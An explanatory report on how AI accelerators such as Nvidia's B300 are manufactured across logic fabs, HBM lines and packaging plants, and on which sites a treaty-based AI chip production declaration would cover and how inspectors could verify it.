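# Which chip fabs, memory lines and packaging plants an AI production declaration would cover

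## How an AI accelerator is made and what a production declaration is

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. The package contains one or more logic dies, which are chips cut from a silicon wafer that do the computing, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the logic dies with data. A production declaration is a formal statement to treaty partners or an inspectorate of which sites make such hardware and what they make. Several draft agreements on AI would oblige states to submit one. The argument for requiring it is largely that few factories are needed to make accelerators, though the number depends on which stages of manufacture are counted.

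Nvidia's B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, is a representative example. The Blackwell generation still accounted for most of Nvidia's system shipments in the quarter to July 2026, according to the company's quarterly report to the US securities regulator (Nvidia, 2026). Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the following quarter and brought in $20 billion of that quarter's $115.8 billion revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Rubin uses a newer 3 nm process but passes through the same kinds of plant.

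### The logic dies

Nvidia is a fabless designer, meaning it owns its chip designs and hires other companies to manufacture them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and Samsung as sources of wafers. Memory comes from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung, while Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Nvidia itself produces a file that specifies the pattern of every layer of the chip. In the keynote transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), chief executive Jensen Huang said Blackwell and its supply chain had taken three years of work. The design stage needs only offices and computers, so there is no factory to declare.

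The file is first turned into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. A mask shop makes them, often one that belongs to the foundry, and Huang said the job can easily take a month. One set can then be used for many wafers of the same design. A B300 has two logic dies because a lithography machine prints only one mask field, or reticle, at a time, and each die already fills a whole field. Nvidia says in a technical post that it joined the two dies with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, so that software treats them as a single GPU.

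The next stage is the fab, the factory that builds circuits on wafers. TSMC starts with a blank silicon disc 300 mm across and adds the circuits layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. The B300 uses a process called 4NP, which belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family despite its name, and its two dies hold 208 billion transistors between them. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives an average manufacturing time of 12 weeks for chips in general and upwards of six months for complex ones. The research group Epoch AI, in the methodology for its data on chip components, assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, with a range of 8 to 14. If the 12-week and 10-week figures both hold for a B300 sold on the last day of December, its logic wafer entered the fab in late July at the latest and left in late October.

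A finished wafer carries dozens of dies. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85% of dies work at advanced nodes, with a lower share for larger dies, and AI accelerator dies are about as large as dies can be. The foundry or an outside test house probes each die and saws the wafer apart, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks.

### The memory stacks

By then a memory maker has long been working on the HBM that goes into the same package. HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on wafers in a DRAM fab. Partway through, the fab etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical connections that let stacked dies exchange signals. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) reports that all the HBM suppliers form the vias in the middle of wafer processing, before the upper layers of wiring. An HBM wafer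 therefore already differs from a PC-memory wafer when it leaves the fab.

The rest is back-end work, which can happen in another building or another country. Workers and machines add solder bumps to the front of the wafer, fix it to a temporary carrier and grind down the back. They add bumps to the back too and remove the carrier. Then they stack the dies on a base die, which connects the memory to the outside, and mould the stack into a block.

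The market research firm TrendForce (2024) estimated that the cycle from wafer start to final packaging takes more than two quarters. That is one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. The estimate predates the 12-layer stacks in the B300. By these figures, the memory in an accelerator sold at the end of December started as a blank wafer around early May, some months before the logic did.

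### Package, board and rack

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. Nearly all leading accelerators use TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which is named for the order of its steps. The plant first sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much denser wiring than a circuit board can hold. At this stage the interposers are still joined in a wafer. A film in Huang's keynote shows 32 dies and 128 stacks going onto one interposer wafer, enough for 16 B200 accelerators. The B200 is the B300's predecessor and also has two logic dies and eight stacks. The film credits this step to TSMC and to two outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), SPIL and Amkor. After moulding and curing, each unit goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the unit's fine contacts far enough apart for a server board.

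A failure at this stage is expensive because it scraps both logic dies and all eight memory stacks along with the package. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before sale, with a range of six to ten weeks, and that this period includes final assembly and testing. At KYEC, a Taiwanese chip-testing company, each Blackwell spends several hours in an oven at 125 °C.

An accelerator's wafer can be made in one country and packaged in another. TSMC's Arizona fab produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.* that the chips still had to go back to Taiwan for completion. A US production declaration at that time would have listed wafers but no accelerators.

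The finished accelerator needs a board, power and cooling before anyone can use it. One board holds two B300s and a Grace processor, Nvidia's own CPU, and 36 of these boards go into a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs. Another holds eight B300s for more conventional servers. Foxconn's robots place over 10,000 components on a Grace Blackwell board, and a complete rack of the B200 generation has 1.2 million parts and weighs 1,800 kg.

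Few companies are named in the steps up to the finished package. Many more are named at the rack stage, where the keynote film lists Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Dell, Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Supermicro, and mentions that there are others. A declaration that covered production only up to the package would concern far fewer companies than one that also covered servers.

### The parts of one B300

One B300 has two logic dies and 288 GB of HBM, in eight stacks of 36 GB. Nvidia's technical post gives eight stacks of 12 layers, but a correction note at its foot gives 12 stacks, which would also make 288 GB if each held 24 GB. TechInsights, in *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, examined a Micron stack from a B300 and found twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies on one base die. Each of those dies holds 3 GB, so the stack holds 36 GB and 288 GB takes eight stacks.

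| Part | Where it comes from | In one B300 | In a rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Logic fab | 2 | 144 |
| DRAM die | DRAM fab | 96 | 6,912 |
| HBM base die | DRAM fab or logic fab | 8 | 576 |
| HBM stack | Stacking site | 8 | 576 |
| Finished package | Advanced packaging plant | 1 | 72 |

The last column excludes the rack's CPUs and networking chips. Anyone counting GPUs also has to define the term, since the keynote film describes the contents of a single rack as 72 Blackwells or 144 GPU dies.

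### What a declaration contains

The declarant is the state or company that must make the declaration. In arms control, the state normally signs, and its companies supply the figures under national law. A declarable site is a factory that the declaration must cover, and the agreement has to define which factories count. It could define them by process, such as any plant that stacks DRAM dies with through-silicon vias (TSVs), or by product and quantity, such as any plant that ships more than a set number of accelerator packages a year.

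An entry for one site would usually give its location and buildings, its owner, what it makes, how much it could make and how much it did make. Some of these fields, including ownership, are harder to fill than they look. A logic die enters Nvidia's inventory once TSMC has delivered it, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia may also buy memory and substrates directly. An OSAT with a CoWoS line may therefore be working on goods that belong to a company with no factory. A form that listed only the building's owner would leave out the owner of the goods.

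Declaring a site requires much less disclosure than declaring its output. A site declaration gives a plant's address and the kind of work it does, and it changes only when someone builds, converts or closes a plant. An output declaration is a continuing record of quantities, which companies guard closely. Declaring capacity falls between the two, because it shows the most a plant could produce but not how much of that capacity it used or for whom.

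Outsiders currently have to estimate most of these quantities. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates. To estimate logic wafer production, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. This gives 244,000 wafers on the 3 nm process for the first quarter of 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of about 215,000 by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. A declaration of output would replace such estimates with the manufacturer's own count.

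A count of wafers would still not be a count of accelerators. Epoch AI works out wafer demand from unit sales, and the same relation in reverse, for a chip with two logic dies, reads:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ 2

Suppose a fab declares 1,000 wafers of B300 dies, each wafer has room for 60 dies, and 95% of packages succeed. The wafers yield about 14,000 accelerators if half the dies work and about 24,000 if 85% do. Converting between wafer and accelerator counts therefore requires either the yields, which manufacturers treat as secrets, or a second declaration from the packaging plant.

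That second declaration creates a timing problem. For accelerators sold in a given quarter, Epoch AI assigns about 77% of the logic wafers, and about two thirds of the packaging and memory, to the quarter before. A fab and a packaging plant that both report honestly for July to September are therefore partly reporting on different accelerators, and in a growing industry the fab's figure will tend to be higher. The agreement has to specify which event counts as production. Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when it is complete, but counts packaging when the chip enters the packaging line.

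Production also differs from sale. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s, an older accelerator, at the end of 2025. Those chips belong in a declaration of what factories made, although no data centre had yet received them.

A declaration is only the declarant's claim. Verification is the separate work of checking whether it is true, by visiting sites, inspecting records, or comparing one site's figures with another's. The parts count helps with such comparisons. If a packaging plant declares 1,000 finished B300s, memory makers must have delivered at least 8,000 stacks for them, so a false figure will stand out unless several companies falsify their records to match.

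A declaration can fail because a listed site reports wrong figures or because the list omits a site. Nuclear inspectors call the corresponding requirements correctness and completeness. The small number of factories mostly makes completeness easier to check. A leading-edge fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a state would struggle to hide one. The small number helps less with correctness, because the operator of a known fab can still misreport how many of its wafers carried accelerator dies.

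## The proposals for declaring chip production and the argument they rest on

No international agreement in force requires states to declare the factories that make AI chips. The idea comes from a model treaty and a series of research papers, nearly all written since 2024. Their argument for monitoring factories is that data centres are too easy to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a site with 5,000 H100s (accelerators from the generation before Blackwell), which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. A state that already had the chips could probably hide many such sites and train one model across all of them. Hiding a chip factory would be much harder, so Scher and Thiergart would track each chip from the fab onwards.

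### Article VI of the model treaty

The most complete proposal is the model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. It is meant to illustrate what governments might sign if they came to fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above a set size. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern it, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Article VI covers chip production.

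Its first paragraph has the technical body coordinate the monitoring of chip factories and their key inputs, in order to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data centre and to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from developing elsewhere. The duty covers facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". The word "potentially" could greatly widen the list. On a broad reading, the duty already covers a fab that makes only phone processors on a 3 nm process, because the fab might be able to make accelerator dies if a customer ordered them.

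The clause also leaves open who decides which facilities qualify. Each state could submit a list of its own plants, or the technical body could compile one from intelligence and records of equipment sales. Only a list from the state or its companies would be a declaration. Article V, on data centres, is much more specific. Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of every chip cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The register gives location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. Article VI requires no such register for factories.

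Monitoring starts at fabrication and covers the production of HBM and logic chips, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. "Assembly" could mean assembling the chip package, but the drafters' notes mention server assembly, which would bring in many more companies.

If tracking is not feasible or nobody has set it up, the second paragraph halts production of AI chips until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. This gives factory owners a strong reason to declare their plants, since a plant the inspectors don't know about cannot lawfully make AI chips. The halt applies only to AI chips, so a mixed fab, which makes accelerator dies and other chips on the same lines, could keep making phone processors, but someone would have to check that it made no AI chips.

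The remaining paragraphs deal with what happens around the factory:

- If an owner closes or converts a monitored plant, the technical body oversees the work, and the monitoring ends once that work is satisfactory.
- Sales of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval. Sales of the machines that make them need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a factory can supply chips for many years after a state leaves the treaty.
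- Sales of either to non-members have a presumption of denial. Other advanced chips, which the draft defines as 28 nm or finer, also need authorisation before they go to non-members.
- The Executive Council may cap the total number of AI chips made each year.

Inspectors could not enforce a cap from a list of sites, so factories would have to declare their output as well.

Several of the most important terms are still undefined. Notes in square brackets defer the definitions of AI chips, production facilities, relevant hardware, the monitoring methods and the exact set of manufacturing stages to an annex. Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspection separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That is a fair precedent for inspection procedures but a weaker one for definitions, because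 a factory manager could not tell from the current text whether the proposed treaty applied to the plant.

The draft offers a provisional definition of AI chips: circuits designed mainly for AI, including GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), and possibly other hardware that someone could repurpose. Ordinary phones and laptops also contain NPUs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and others. For data centres, they avoid the problem by measuring the computing power of a whole cluster, whatever chips it contains. A factory makes individual dies and packages, so it has no cluster to measure.

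### What other proposals would ask of a factory

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs. It has no separate category for declaring factories, presumably because tracking and inspection both require a list of them. The proposals differ mainly in how much else a factory would have to reveal.

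A complete halt would require the least information. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI hardware. Governments would need to know where the fabs are and whether they are running, and satellite images and electricity use can help show this. Barnett and colleagues see no technological barrier to verifying a shutdown. They rate inspections of working fabs one grade lower, as needing significant effort.

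Scher and Thiergart had been more optimistic about inspections, rating them highly feasible in under a year. The two papers use different scales, but Scher worked on both, and the later rating is more cautious. Scher and Thiergart combine three measures. Companies at key points in the supply chain would register their production sites with a central verifier. They would also keep a chain of custody, a record of each transfer and period of storage as components move between firms. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview staff and audit inventories, partly to check that each fab has the capacity it claims, which presupposes that the fab has declared its capacity.

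An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), suggested a way to test such a capacity figure without seeing the order book. Inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to calculate its maximum output. Suppose a fab has 20 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, each machine can expose 1,500 wafer layers a day, and each wafer needs 15 such layers. The fab cannot finish more than 2,000 wafers a day, whatever its records show. This maximum covers wafers of every kind, so inspectors could use it to detect an impossible total but not a false split between accelerators and phone chips. Wasil and colleagues were mainly concerned with illegal data centres and training runs, and they named concealed manufacturing as the obvious way to evade fab inspections.

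Other proposals go further and cover the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material.

The registry in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would first record each chip at the fab, so the fab would have to report individual units. For agreements that restrict research into better AI chips as well as frontier AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that chip manufacturers cooperate with verifiers, who could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking finished chips apart. Chip companies guard their designs closely, so such cooperation would probably meet more resistance than a list of buildings.

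*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the longest study of the subject, calls verification of the chip supply chain important for many of the agreements it examines, but leaves the details to other publications for lack of space. It explains that inspectors usually start from declarations because a state can easily show that something exists but can hardly prove that something does not. A declared fab gives inspectors a definite claim to test, while other efforts look for anything the declaration omitted.

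### Five premises

The case for these proposals is that chip production is unusually easy to declare and check. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. A few sites make nearly all accelerators.
2. Every accelerator must pass through those sites.
3. Inspectors can tell accelerator output apart from other output there.
4. Nobody could build an undeclared site unnoticed.
5. Someone has the authority to make each site declare.

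Most of the literature quickly concludes from the small number of sites that monitoring production is feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten draw this conclusion after noting that TSMC dominates advanced packaging and fabricates almost all advanced logic, that three firms make HBM, and that only ASML makes EUV machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this concentration as an asset that governments should preserve through export controls on chipmaking equipment, partly because inspectors would have fewer facilities to monitor. Having fewer facilities reduces inspectors' work, but they would still need permission to enter the right fab and would have to know which wafers to count there.

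A high market share also does not show that every accelerator passes through the listed sites. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips for AI at around 90%, but acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. A plant with a few per cent of world output would hardly change the market figures, but it could supply a secret project for years.

One note in the model treaty's commentary describes AI chips as easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Another explains that monitoring is complicated because a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. Both can be true at different stages of production. A finished package has HBM beside the logic die, but a wafer in a logic fab has no HBM yet, so the easiest sign is missing where monitoring is supposed to begin.

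Article VI depends on separating accelerators from phone processors because it lets production continue. A moratorium on all cutting-edge chips would not require that distinction, but it would also stop the supply of new phone processors.

The researchers generally regard a covert fab as infeasible today, but they say much less about who would have authority over fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they acknowledge may limit a declaration before technical ones do. The model treaty illustrates the problem of authority, because its first two council members would be the United States and China, while the most important manufacturer is based in Taiwan, which would need a special arrangement.

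### What counts as one site

Even the number of sites is less settled than the argument suggests. The published counts range from two or three to dozens:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three plants | TSMC's 5 nm process family | Scher and colleagues |
| A small handful of companies | Cutting-edge chips | *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* |
| Fewer than 20 facilities | New cutting-edge AI chips | Scher and Thiergart |
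| Fewer than two dozen facilities | Chips below 14 nm, as of 2023 | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Dozens of fabs | Highly advanced chips | Barnett and colleagues |

These counts cover only logic chips, so memory and packaging plants would add to them. They differ partly because they cover different processes and use different units. The lowest figure covers only the 5 nm family, and Nvidia has since begun shipping Rubin on 3 nm. The sources that give "fewer than 20" and "dozens" both cite *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry and colleagues (2024), which suggests that the numbers are loose descriptions and that nobody has yet compiled a proper list.

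TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan shows how much the unit can change. Despite its name, it is a campus of several fab buildings, which TSMC calls phases, and it runs both 5 nm and 3 nm processes. Suppose for simplicity that it has eight phases, four for each process.

If production were declared by firm, a single entry for TSMC would cover Fab 18. TSMC holds the order books and can answer for every plant, including any it builds later. But the entry would also cover older fabs that make chips for cars and appliances, and it would not give inspectors an address to visit.

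Counting by campus gives one entry with an address and a perimeter. This simplifies access, because inspectors could negotiate it once and then move between buildings. But it tracks growth poorly, because TSMC could add a ninth phase without adding an entry to the list. A single output figure would also combine two processes and many customers.

Counting by building gives eight entries. A new phase would require a new entry, and outsiders could compare the list with satellite images. The ceiling based on lithography machines also works best when counting by building, provided that wafers do not move between buildings partway through production. If they do, inspectors would have to record the transfers or treat the connected buildings as one.

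In a mixed fab, a production line may not exist as a fixed place, even though it sounds like the most precise unit to declare. The same machines can process a wafer of accelerators and then a wafer of phone chips, so an "accelerator line" is a share of the production schedule. If it declared by line, TSMC would have to revise its declaration whenever orders changed, and each revision would reveal something about its customers.

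No single unit works for every part of a declaration. For Fab 18, the most workable arrangement would probably make TSMC responsible for the declaration, give inspectors access to the campus, and record capacity for each building. Fab 18 would then add either one or eight to the world total, depending on whether someone counted campuses or buildings.

### A named list or a general criterion

The missing annex could name the factories or set a test for deciding which ones qualify. A list would name Fab 18 and its eight phases, so nobody could dispute that they were covered, and inspectors could plan their visits at once. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap. That method suited a fixed set of ships. Chip companies keep building and converting fabs, so a list of fabs would soon be out of date.

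Adding the ninth phase would then be a political decision. Under the model treaty, the technical body can propose changes to technical definitions, but each Executive Council member can veto them. The United States or China could therefore keep a new factory off the list.

A criterion would cover the new phase automatically, but how much of the campus it covered would depend on its wording. A test based on capability, such as any fab that can make logic chips at 5 nm or finer, would cover all eight phases even if some made only phone processors. A test based on product would cover only the phases then making accelerator dies, and coverage could change when TSMC moved an order between buildings. Process names can also mislead, since Nvidia's 4NP belongs to the 5 nm family. The annex would need a physical measure or a list of named processes so that a manufacturer could not avoid declaring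 a fab by renaming its process.

A treaty can combine the two approaches. It would state the criterion, each state would apply it and submit the resulting list of sites, and inspectors could challenge omissions. A capability test seems safer for listing sites because it does not depend on confidential orders, though the list would be longer and would include some factories that have never made an accelerator. Product and quantity could then determine which of the listed sites must also declare output.

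### Chips that already exist

Even if all five premises hold, a declaration of new production would not show where the chips that factories have already shipped are. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

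Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities housing only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder to owners and leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 200 hidden sites of 5,000 chips each.

Factories could help narrow the gap by declaring past output as well. Barnett and colleagues propose that manufacturers and distributors trace past shipments along with new ones. These records could show how many chips were made and who first received them, but a chip may since have changed hands, crossed a border or broken down. The model treaty therefore has a separate process for finding existing chips, combining compulsory reporting with intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers.

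One objection is that newly made chips will soon outnumber the old ones, so the effort may not be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They also note that AI chips typically last only a few years, which should reduce that number over time. But they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, and the owners of a hidden site kept up with the research, 5,000 chips could do after two years what had once taken 45,000.

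## Logic fabs that make accelerator dies

Outside China, three companies make logic chips in volume at 5 nm or finer: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC makes the main dies of nearly all leading accelerators. Samsung has a few smaller accelerator customers. Intel has suitable fabs but no known volume order for an accelerator, so the reason to include it in a register is what its fabs could make.

### TSMC

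TSMC counts six "Gigafabs" for 300 mm wafers in Taiwan on its website, but four in its annual report for 2025. Both sources give the same company-wide capacity of over 17 million wafers a year. The counts probably differ because TSMC defines a Gigafab as a fab that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month, and two of the six sites are new and probably still below that.

The six are Fabs 12, 14, 15, 18, 20 and 22. Only Fabs 18, 20 and 22 run processes of 5 nm or finer. With Fab 21 in Arizona, TSMC has four leading-edge sites.

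TSMC discloses which sites run a process and what kinds of product use it, but not which building makes each customer's chips. This hardly matters for 3 nm, because Fab 18 in Tainan is the only TSMC site with a 3 nm process in volume production. The next 3 nm fabs, in Tainan, Arizona and Japan, start between 2027 and 2028, according to the transcript of TSMC's October earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Every 3 nm accelerator die TSMC sells in December 2026 must come from Fab 18. That covers Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3, Microsoft's Maia 200 and the computing dies of AMD's MI350 series.

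Fab 18 is also a mixed fab. techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes a call in which chief executive C. C. Wei listed makers of AI chips, phones, cars and connected devices as 3 nm customers, and also mentioned base dies for HBM stacks. A base die ends up inside an accelerator but is not its logic die, so the annex would have to state whether a wafer of base dies counts.

Chips in the 5 nm family, which includes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell and AMD's MI300, could come from Fab 18 or from the first building of Fab 21 in Arizona. That building has made 4 nm wafers since the end of 2024, and Blackwell wafers have come from Arizona since October 2025. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese magazine Mirror Media, reports that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Microsoft have fully booked the Arizona plant. Apple sells phones and computers, so this customer list does not show how many of the wafers hold accelerator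 dies.

Fabs 20 and 22, which run TSMC's newer 2 nm process, are probable producers of accelerator dies, but only AMD and TSMC could confirm it. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2025, mainly at Fab 22 in Kaohsiung (Focus Taiwan, 2025). By February 2026 Fab 20 in Hsinchu was also producing, with an expected output of 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds up Expansion in Taiwan* (2026). In the third quarter 2 nm brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue. AMD chose the process for the computing dies of its MI450 series, which it scheduled for the second half of 2026. In its annual report, TSMC credits 2 nm and 3 nm together with the latest phone processors and "the newest AI accelerators", so those accelerators may all have been on 3 nm.

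### Samsung and Intel

Samsung runs its leading-edge logic lines at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Most of their output is for phones, including the Exynos 2600, which Samsung began making on its 2 nm process in late 2025. Samsung's accelerator orders are small. Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, uses Samsung's 5 nm process for an inference chip called Atom and the 4 nm process for its successor, Rebel-Quad, which has HBM in the package, as Nvidia's chips do. Groq, an American designer whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, also chose Samsung's 4 nm process for its second-generation chip.

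Samsung does not announce which campus fills an order, so an outsider has to list both. Pyeongtaek complicates the list because it also makes DRAM and flash memory. Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* puts the campus's capacity at about 650,000 wafers a month for logic, DRAM and flash combined. That figure comes from a market-research blog and may be rough, but even an exact total would be of little use to an inspector trying to determine logic capacity.

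Samsung's third site, in Taylor, Texas, is not yet in volume production, but in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract to have its AI6 chip made there. Tesla wants the chip for cars and robots as well as data centres, so part of the order may fall outside any definition of an accelerator.

Intel makes PC processors on 18A, its newest process, at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona. It uses the slightly older Intel 4 and Intel 3 processes at Leixlip, Ireland, and Hillsboro, Oregon, mainly for PC and server processors. All three sites have EUV machines and could make accelerator dies, but TSMC makes Intel's own accelerator, Gaudi 3, on its 5 nm process. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would have a chip made on 18A but did not name the chip.

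Intel's process names also show why names can be a poor basis for deciding which fabs a treaty covers. In 2021 Intel renamed its 10 nm process Intel 7 and its planned 7 nm process Intel 4. A treaty that covered "5 nm or finer" would exclude the Irish fab under the old name and include it under the new one, even though the machines would be the same. The register below puts Intel 4 in the 5 nm class, which is roughly how it compares with TSMC's processes.

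| Site | Place | Owner | Node | Accelerators made | Other products | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18 | Tainan, Taiwan | TSMC | 5 and 3 nm | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin, AMD MI350, Amazon Trainium3, Microsoft Maia 200 | Phone, PC, server and car chips; HBM base dies | Volume |
| Fab 21, first building | Phoenix, US | TSMC | 5 nm family (4 nm) | Nvidia Blackwell | Apple chips | Volume |
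| Fab 20 | Hsinchu, Taiwan | TSMC | 2 nm | Probably AMD MI450 | Phone and server processors | Volume, expanding |
| Fab 22 | Kaohsiung, Taiwan | TSMC | 2 nm | Probably AMD MI450 | Phone and server processors | Volume, expanding |
| Hwaseong | South Korea | Samsung | 5 to 2 nm | Possibly Rebellions | Phone processors | Volume |
| Pyeongtaek | South Korea | Samsung | 5 and 4 nm | Possibly Rebellions, Groq | Phone chips; DRAM and flash | Volume |
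| Taylor | Texas, US | Samsung | 2 nm | Tesla AI6 planned | None yet | In preparation |
| Fab 52 | Chandler, US | Intel | 18A | None known | PC and server processors | Volume |
| Hillsboro | Oregon, US | Intel | Intel 4, Intel 3, 18A | None known | Server processors; process development | Volume and development |
| Fab 34 | Leixlip, Ireland | Intel | Intel 4, Intel 3 | None known | PC and server processors | Volume |

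Samsung's entry is marked "possibly" because the order is public but Samsung hasn't disclosed which campus will fill it. TSMC's Fabs 20 and 22 share an entry under accelerators for the same reason.

### Are there only two or three plants?

In their commentary on the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suppose that two or three plants support the 5 nm node. This is correct if each campus counts as one plant and only TSMC's node is included, because TSMC runs that node only at Fab 18 and Fab 21. Including Samsung's 5 nm and 4 nm lines raises the number to four, and adding Intel's fabs in Ireland and Oregon raises it to six.

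Even TSMC's share of the list is longer when counted by building. When TSMC started 3 nm production at the end of 2022, it described Fab 18 as a site of eight phases, each with a cleanroom about twice the usual size. It has not published how the phases are now split between 5 nm and 3 nm, and the split keeps changing. In 张's transcript, Wei explains that TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm. A building could therefore come off a list of 5 nm plants even though no plant had opened or closed.

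The remark is also dated. In the third quarter of 2026, the 5 nm family accounted for 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3 nm for 33%. An annex that covered only 5 nm would miss Rubin. Extending it to all finer nodes would fix this but make the list longer.

### How much of the capacity is TSMC's

TSMC gives its share of foundry industry revenue in 2025 as 40%, but that market includes packaging, mask-making and old processes, so the figure is a poor guide to its share of accelerator dies. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC's share at 5 nm and below is 90%, with low and high cases of 85% and 95%. It took this assumption from analysts, whose figures may include 7 nm.

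Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced 400,000 wafers on 3 nm and 576,000 on 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025. If those wafers were 90% of the world total, all other manufacturers together produced about 109,000. The low and high cases for TSMC's share give roughly 172,000 and 51,000.

At the cautious yields in the earlier B300 example (60 dies per wafer, half of them working), even a tenth of the capacity, or 109,000 wafers, would make about 1.5 million accelerators of that size in a quarter. Samsung and Intel could not do this, because they have other customers, their yields differ, and nobody has enough memory or advanced packaging for that many accelerators. Even so, a list that stopped at TSMC would leave a large gap.

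TSMC's advanced production is concentrated at one campus, Fab 18 in Tainan. Blackridge Research puts it at roughly 270,000 wafers a month, or 810,000 a quarter, which would be about three quarters of Epoch AI's quarterly world total of about 1.09 million 5 nm and 3 nm wafers. That fraction could be off by a good deal, because the two figures come from different methods and one measures capacity while the other measures output. But only a very large error would make Fab 18 unimportant, so inspectors with access to only one logic site should choose it.

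### A fab that could make accelerators but does not

Suppose one phase of Fab 18 makes only phone processors on 3 nm, and the phase next door makes Rubin dies on the same process. If TSMC decided to move some of the Rubin work to the phone-processor phase, it would already have the masks, recipes and trained engineers. TSMC runs its Gigafabs through a central management system and advertises cheaper requalification of products as one benefit. The phone-processor phase could finish its first accelerator wafers after little more than one production cycle, which takes three to six months.

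Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, by contrast, could not make Nvidia's Rubin chips with the existing masks. The transistors, wiring rules and library of standard circuits are specific to TSMC's process, so engineers would have to redo the physical design for Intel's 18A process, order new masks and run test wafers. This usually takes a year or more, but most of the delay occurs in design offices, which factory inspectors would not visit. By the time unfamiliar masks reached the fab, inspectors would have only a few months' warning there too.

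A rule that covered only actual producers would leave both buildings off the register. Ireland would not have to open a fab to inspectors over a product it has never made, and a phone company would not have to worry about inspectors near its unreleased processors. The state would also have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

But such a rule, like any product test, has the weakness that coverage depends on confidential orders. If the first accelerator wafers at Fab 22 were AMD's, the fab would have had to be declared from the day AMD's order entered the line. Publishing the entry would reveal AMD's schedule to Nvidia. Inspectors would also have no earlier record of a newly declared fab's capacity, so they could not tell whether the accelerator work had begun last week or last year.

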